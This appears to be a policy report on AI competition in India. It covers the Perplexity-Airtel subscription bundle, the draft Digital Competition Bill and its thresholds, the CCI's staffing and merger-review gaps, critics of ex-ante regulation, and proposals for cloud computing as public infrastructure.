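The best evidence on usage comes from estimates by two app-data firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, reported in Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026). People in India downloaded Perplexity's app 56 million times in the seven months when the offer was open, but only 3.3 million times between February and July 2026. Monthly active users fell much less, from a peak of 22 million in October 2025 to around 14 million in July 2026. They had averaged about 2.6 million in the first half of 2025.

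Even the peak equalled only 6% of Airtel's customer base, and some of those users presumably had no connection with Airtel. Appfigures also found that downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed broadly stable while Perplexity's rose sharply. So the deal brought Perplexity many new users without visibly reducing the number of new users its main rivals gained.

It is less clear whether people will pay. Appfigures puts Perplexity's net mobile revenue in India at $156,000 for July 2026, more than double the December 2025 figure. That is about one US cent for each of 14 million active users. Some of the increase may come from people who forgot to cancel, and Sensor Tower can't separate them from willing subscribers. July was also too early to tell, because each free year began when the customer activated it. Only the earliest free years had ended by then, and the last will end in January 2027.

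None of these estimates covers small Indian companies, which have the most to fear from the giveaways. If a pupil in Pune already has a free premium assistant from Google, OpenAI or Perplexity, a tutoring startup has to persuade the parents to pay for something narrower. The startup can't afford to give away a year of service to millions of people, as Google and OpenAI can. Critics made the same objection to Free Basics, and it is a stronger argument against the AI bundles than the claim that they lock users in. But supporting it would take evidence of how Indian apps' sales changed after July 2025, which nobody seems to have collected.

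### Other countries in the Global South

Suri has taken part in a wider discussion of these questions. *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026) lists Suri among 49 participants in a round table in New Delhi that February. Suri did not write the brief, and the list does not show which of its claims Suri supports. Shobhit S., Sanjay and Nayyar all work for the Indian organisation IT for Change, and Nayyar thanks Sanjay for feedback on the ProMarket article, so agreement among these texts should not count as independent confirmation.

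Shobhit S. and Sanjay make a broader claim than Nayyar and Suri do, arguing that companies in rich countries decide how AI develops while the Global South bears much of the social and environmental harm. Besides the dependence of local startups, they point to large firms hiring away skilled researchers and to infrastructure on a scale that most governments could not match. The brief therefore proposes "baselines", conditions that every AI market should meet, and "redlines", practices that governments should not permit. The redlines include exclusive dealing and bundling that extend a firm's dominance. The Airtel deal might be acceptable under that wording, since neither partner is clearly dominant in AI search.

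Their chapter on AI markets relies on global investment figures and the conduct of American companies. It has no study of Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia comparable to the 419-startup study. One of its main examples is Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which they acknowledge had already ended when the brief came out.

India's dependence on foreign chips and models is the part of the argument that applies best to other countries, because few of them make either. Smaller countries may well be more dependent than India, which has its own cloud companies and is attracting very large data-centre investments. The argument about bundled subscriptions applies less well elsewhere, because Perplexity, Google and OpenAI gave them away in a country with more than a billion internet subscribers, and a country with ten million would offer them much less in return.

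To get around the shortage of local evidence, participants in the 2025 round table suggested that authorities consider cases against Google, Meta and Microsoft in other countries before presuming those firms innocent. That makes sense where a company uses the same contract in every country, as Google might with makers of Android devices. It is riskier for telecom bundles, where the result may depend on local details such as whether the app comes installed on the phone and how many customers the telecom company has.

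## Which competition tools fit

Nayyar, Suri and Bedi prefer an ex-ante law, and India has had a draft of one, the Digital Competition Bill, since March 2024. A government committee wrote it for digital platforms in general, not for AI, so how much it would help a company that rents GPUs and foundation models depends on the bill's details.

### How the draft bill would work

The duties would apply only to large firms that provide one of nine "core digital services". Economic Laws Practice's *ELP Competition Update* (2024) lists these as search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, cloud services, advertising and online intermediation. Online intermediation includes app stores.

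A firm would have to pass two size tests over the preceding three financial years. It would pass the financial test if it had turnover in India of 4,000 crore rupees (about $480 million), global turnover of $30 billion, sales through its platform in India of 16,000 crore rupees, or a market value of $75 billion. It would pass the user test if its service had 10 million end users or 10,000 business users in India. A firm that passed both would have 90 days to report itself to the CCI. The CCI could also designate smaller firms on grounds such as network effects or their users' dependence.

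A designated firm could not favour its own products, use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, or stop users from installing other companies' software. It also could not "require or incentivise" customers of the listed service to use its other products, unless these were integral to the service. If the Pune tutoring company's cloud provider were designated, it could not use the company's private records to build a rival tutoring app, and a cloud credit that also paid for the provider's own AI models might count as a forbidden incentive.

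The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover. For a firm with $300 billion in turnover, that would be $30 billion, almost 190 times what the CCI fined Google in the Android case.

The bill's list of core digital services does not include foundation models. OpenAI would easily pass the $75 billion test and has far more than 10 million users in India, but the CCI could not designate it without deciding that ChatGPT was a search engine or another listed service. It could not designate Nvidia either, because selling chips is not a core digital service. The government could add a category after consulting the CCI. Until then, the bill would apply to AI mainly through cloud services, where the evidence of concentration is also better.

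### What the CIS researchers wanted changed

Nayyar and colleagues supported ex-ante rules because competition cases take too long. One case they mention, about Google ranking its own services above those of rivals, has a 2012 case number, and the CCI decided it in 2018. The CCI ordered a newer inquiry in November 2024 and closed it 22 months later without a penalty, according to Business Standard's *CCI closes antitrust inquiry against Google over real-money gaming apps* (2026). By then, Parliament had banned real-money games, which removed much of the market the inquiry was about.

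An ex-ante law would still leave some delays, because firms could appeal to a tribunal and then to the Supreme Court, as Google did over Android. The committee wanted a separate tribunal bench for such appeals, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Committee Report Summary*.

The CIS researchers asked the committee to add virtual assistants, which the EU's Digital Markets Act covers. They argued that Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta could use assistants to control what people learn and which businesses they find. In 2024 the category mostly meant products like Siri and Alexa. Today it might also cover AI chatbots that book a taxi or choose a shop for the user. If so, adding virtual assistants would be the most useful of the CIS proposals for AI. The category would probably still not cover a company that only sells other businesses access to its model.

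They also wanted the CCI to set separate size thresholds for each service. Nayyar (2024), in *Summary of Comments to the Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024*, explains that identical thresholds could miss a firm that dominates just one service. This matters for cloud services because a provider may have a few thousand corporate customers whose apps serve millions of people.

Another request was to write the duties for each service into the law itself, since companies can't be sure what words like "fair" require. But Parliament would then have to amend the law whenever the market changed, and duties written in early 2024 would probably not have covered AI agents.

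Nayyar and colleagues doubted that fines alone would deter large firms. They cited the economic rule that the expected fine should equal either the harm done or the offender's gain plus a safety margin. If a practice earns a company $100 million and the company sees a one in four chance of having to pay a fine, the fine must exceed $400 million to make the practice unprofitable.

Their examples don't quite test this rule. They compare Facebook's $5 billion privacy fine in the United States with its entire 2018 profit of $22 billion, when the relevant number is what Facebook gained from the violations. They also say Apple ran up €50 million in Dutch fines instead of letting dating apps use other payment methods. But Apple changed its terms in June 2022, after the fines reached their cap.

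The CIS researchers therefore recommended behavioural and structural remedies alongside fines. A behavioural remedy might order a cloud provider to stop giving its own models better terms, while a structural remedy might make it sell its model business. The case for a structural remedy is that a firm that owns both businesses always has a reason to favour itself, so the regulator has to keep watching it. The gap in the bill is smaller than the submission first implied, because the CCI could order a firm to stop or modify its conduct. The researchers later corrected their description of the committee's reliance on civil penalties, changing "solely" to "predominantly". The Competition Act already lets the CCI order the division of a dominant enterprise.

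Nayyar and colleagues also asked for formal coordination between the CCI and other regulators, especially the Data Protection Board. They based this on a British forum where the competition, privacy, communications and financial regulators work together. If a cloud company trained a model on pupils' records without consent, for example, both the CCI and the Data Protection Board might have a case.

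### Whether the CCI has enough people

The CCI and its investigation arm had about 124 staff, with 71 of their 195 sanctioned posts vacant. Nayyar and colleagues compare that with more than 800 permanent staff at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), over 870 in the European Commission's competition department and about 600 at South Korea's authority. The Indian figures come from the CCI's 2022–23 annual report, so they are more than three years old and may be out of date.

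The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the British authority also enforces consumer law and the European department polices government subsidies. Still, 124 people is very few for an economy of India's size, and some of them would have to run the new regime while others ran the old one. Economic Laws Practice, a law firm, warned that a lack of resources could weaken enforcement of both laws. The CIS researchers wanted the CCI to hire engineers and data scientists as well as lawyers. Hiring them first would make sense, since the CCI needs them with or without the bill.

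### How an AI partnership can escape merger review

A parliamentary committee had listed mergers among ten anti-competitive practices in digital markets, but the draft bill left them out. Nayyar and colleagues wanted the new law to require large digital firms to notify deals, or else wanted the CCI to publish guidelines on digital mergers. They worried about "platform envelopment", in which a company dominant in one market enters another and bundles the two products. Their example is Google, which bundled Search with Android and could pay for its entry with advertising money that rivals lacked.

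Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how a deal can escape merger review. Britain's CMA can review a deal when one company gains control of another, and it recognises several levels of control, the lowest being "material influence". It found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Moving up to the next level, de facto control, would have counted as a new merger, but in March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not done so. There was therefore no merger to review, and the CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

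Indian law also uses material influence as its test of control, so the CCI could in principle review a deal like this at the start. The bigger obstacle is size, because the transaction-value test India added in September 2024 applies only to deals worth more than 2,000 crore rupees, roughly $240 million. Nayyar and colleagues point out that the CCI, unlike the authorities in China, Brazil and South Korea, cannot call in deals below its thresholds. If Google bought 10% of the Pune company for 20 crore rupees in a deal that included its pupils' data, the CCI would probably never see the deal. There might be no acquisition to notify if Google exchanged cloud credits for the data without buying shares.

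The 2025 round table's suggestions address this gap. According to Nayyar and Suri, they included examining private contracts between Big Tech and startups, such as partnerships and minority investments, for competition concerns. Nayyar and Suri do not specify which contracts the CCI should examine or when. Examining all of them would overwhelm an authority of 124 people, so a short notification for deals that combine shares, cloud spending and data would be more realistic.

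Minority stakes have already proved difficult for the CCI. Kharbanda (2026) recounts in *After Amazon V. CCI* how the CCI imposed India's largest merger penalty on Amazon over what the company had disclosed about its 49% stake in Future Coupons, and how the Supreme Court set that penalty aside.

The note also lists "abuse of superior bargaining power" as a theory of harm that India could adopt. In Japan, which has such a rule, the authority asks whether one company depends so heavily on another that it must accept unfair terms, and need not prove that the stronger company dominates a whole market. Such a rule would help a startup locked in to one of the three big cloud providers. But nearly every large supplier has some locked-in customers, so without limits the CCI could end up settling ordinary contract disputes.

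### The case against ex-ante rules

Coniglio, who directs competition policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, finds no market failure in any of the nine services. In *Comments to Management Development Institute*, Coniglio (2026) writes that the Indian cloud market is growing fast and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete with one another and with cheaper Indian providers such as Yotta and Reliance Jio.

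A growing market can still have locked-in customers, so the first point proves little. The cheaper Indian rivals are more interesting. Startups that stay with a hyperscaler despite them may do so because its service is better or because leaving would cost too much. Carnegie's earlier interviews found both reasons. An ex-ante law is much easier to justify if switching costs are the main reason, but nobody has measured them for Indian AI companies.

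The trade association CCIA also objects, in *India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), that bundling and self-preferencing often lower costs or improve security, and that a firm should be able to defend them on those grounds. This is a fair criticism, although the draft's exception for "integral" products gives firms a partial defence. In *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, Bhandari (2025) likewise says that the practices are not anti-competitive in themselves and that authorities usually weigh each case. However, weighing each case takes years.

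CCIA adds that Europe's rules have delayed new features and done little to open markets to rivals. In *The Global Race to Rein in Big Tech*, Jiravuttipong (2026) credits the same rules with making Apple allow alternative app stores, connecting WhatsApp to rival messaging services and giving Google's users more control over their data. Both accounts could be right, because a firm can change its conduct without losing customers to rivals.

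Carnegie India argues that the CCI already has effective powers but uses them too little, and that nobody had assessed how concentrated the markets were. The CCI's AI study, published eight months later, provides only part of that assessment because it has no figure for the GPU capacity that startups can rent. The vacancies may explain some of the CCI's underuse of its powers, but they are also a reason to doubt that a new law would work any better.

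Most of these critics have ties to the companies concerned. Google and Amazon are members of CCIA, and their Indian units helped fund the Carnegie India research. SOMO's *Big Tech Lobbying in India* says three trade associations funded by Big Tech reportedly asked the Trump administration to treat the bill as a regulatory tariff. None of this makes the critics' arguments wrong, and Suri's fellowship also came from a funder with its own position. Indian platforms such as Zomato, Swiggy and Oyo opposed the bill too.

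### The CCI study's recommendations and Nayyar's reply

The CCI took a much lighter approach in its 2025 AI study. According to Nayyar in The India Forum, the CCI recommended that dominant companies audit their own AI systems and disclose more about them, that India build national computing infrastructure and open data repositories, and that the CCI itself promote compliance through advocacy.

Nayyar, writing alone, objects that these proposals "sidestep questions of competition law altogether". Nayyar argues that the CCI treats competition and innovation as the same thing, so it lists a shortage of skilled staff alongside the power of the hyperscalers but offers remedies mainly for the shortage. Nayyar wants to revive the bill and ban certain practices in advance, including bundling AI models into existing products and signing exclusive, opaque deals with suppliers.

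Nayyar is right about self-audits, since a company that benefits from a restrictive contract is unlikely to report it as a problem. The criticism is weaker on computing infrastructure, because extra capacity could lower the cloud prices that startups complained about in the CCI's survey. Nayyar's own remedy also has a gap, as the 2024 draft would not have covered Nvidia, a main example in the article.

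### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Reports differ on whether and when the government withdrew the bill. Moneycontrol's *Centre mulling to drop ‘ex-ante’ regulations from revised Digital Competition Bill* (2025) dates the withdrawal to September 2024, while Bhandari called the bill "recently withdrawn" in August 2025. That same month, a minister told the upper house of Parliament only that the government needed market studies before going further, in an answer reproduced by TaxGuru (2025). TelecomLive's *Govt to withdraw draft Digital Competition Bill* reports a decision to withdraw the draft "in its current form" and write a new one after a study. Part of the confusion is probably over wording, because the government had only published the draft for comment and could drop it without any formal step in Parliament.

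The promised study began in mid-2026. The Management Development Institute, which also carried out the CCI's AI study, is running it. Inc42's *MCA To Commission Study On Digital Competition Bill* adds that the study is meant to suggest ways to address the concerns of major technology firms. In 2025, Moneycontrol's sources thought the government might drop ex-ante rules entirely. A year later, CCIA reported that officials were inclined to keep them but apply them mainly to global giants.

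| Size test | 2024 draft | Highest range under study, according to CCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover in India | 4,000 crore rupees | 30,000–50,000 crore rupees |
| Sales through the platform in India | 16,000 crore rupees | 75,000–100,000 crore rupees |
| End users in India | 10 million | 250–500 million |
| Global turnover | $30 billion | Unchanged |
| Global market value | $75 billion | Unchanged |

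A firm needs to meet only one of the financial tests, so raising the Indian figures would exempt many Indian companies, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still qualify because of their global size. CCIA calls this discrimination against US firms. Coniglio asks for lower thresholds for the same reason and warns that the United States might open a trade investigation, as it has over the EU's rules. This trade argument has little bearing on whether startups are locked in.

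For AI, the number of business users matters most, because few cloud providers have hundreds of millions of direct users. CCIA says the study is testing a minimum of 10 million to 500 million business users, which would exclude every cloud provider. That range is probably a mistake, since Coniglio's completed questionnaire includes an option of 10,000 to 100,000. If a new draft used numbers close to CCIA's, the law would lose most of its relevance to AI startups.

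CCIA expected the study to finish around October 2026 and a new draft to follow in December or February. No new draft had appeared by early December. Parliament next sits from 21 to 30 December (Outlook India, *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*), which leaves little time to pass a contested law. Surabhi (2026) reported in July, in *CCI may consider market study on digital economy*, that the CCI may also study digital companies itself.

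### Cloud computing as public infrastructure

India could also give startups an alternative to existing cloud providers through digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared systems built on open standards. The best-known Indian example is the payments network UPI, which lets customers of different banks and apps pay one another. In a fellowship project, Suri is examining whether something similar could work for the cloud, but no findings specific to the project seem to be public yet.

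Open Cloud Compute, a project of the Bengaluru non-profit People+ai, is the closest existing design. Many small data centres would follow common standards, so that a customer could find and rent capacity from any of them through one network. The network would not need to own the servers, much as UPI does not own the banks.

Common standards would help most with switching costs. Suppose a startup saves 25,000 rupees a month, the middle of Chandrasekhar's estimate, by moving its model training to an Indian provider. If rewriting its software for the move cost 300,000 rupees (an invented figure), the startup would need a year to recover that cost. If common standards cut the cost to 50,000 rupees, it would need two months. A law could have a similar effect by requiring the big providers to support data portability and interoperability, which CCIA lists among the duties the bill would likely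 impose.

Participants in the 2025 round table saw promise in UPI and the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), a shared network for online shopping that charged no commission at the time. Many preferred ONDC's technical design to UPI's. But they doubted that a late entrant could displace an established platform, even with public backing, and warned that Big Tech could find new technical ways to keep customers from leaving. Their doubt about late entrants may be too strong for the cloud, where a startup can move one training job without waiting for others to switch. It applies better to databases, log-ins and other tools that a company builds its whole product around.

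The comparison with UPI also fails on hardware. Handling one more payment costs almost nothing because a payment is only a message, whereas training a model takes thousands of hours on GPUs that somebody has to buy. E2E Networks, the Indian provider in Chandrasekhar's example, rents out Nvidia chips, and most of the GPUs that the government subsidises through its IndiaAI Mission are also Nvidia's. So even if a public network freed the Pune company from Amazon or Google, much of the money could still go to Nvidia.
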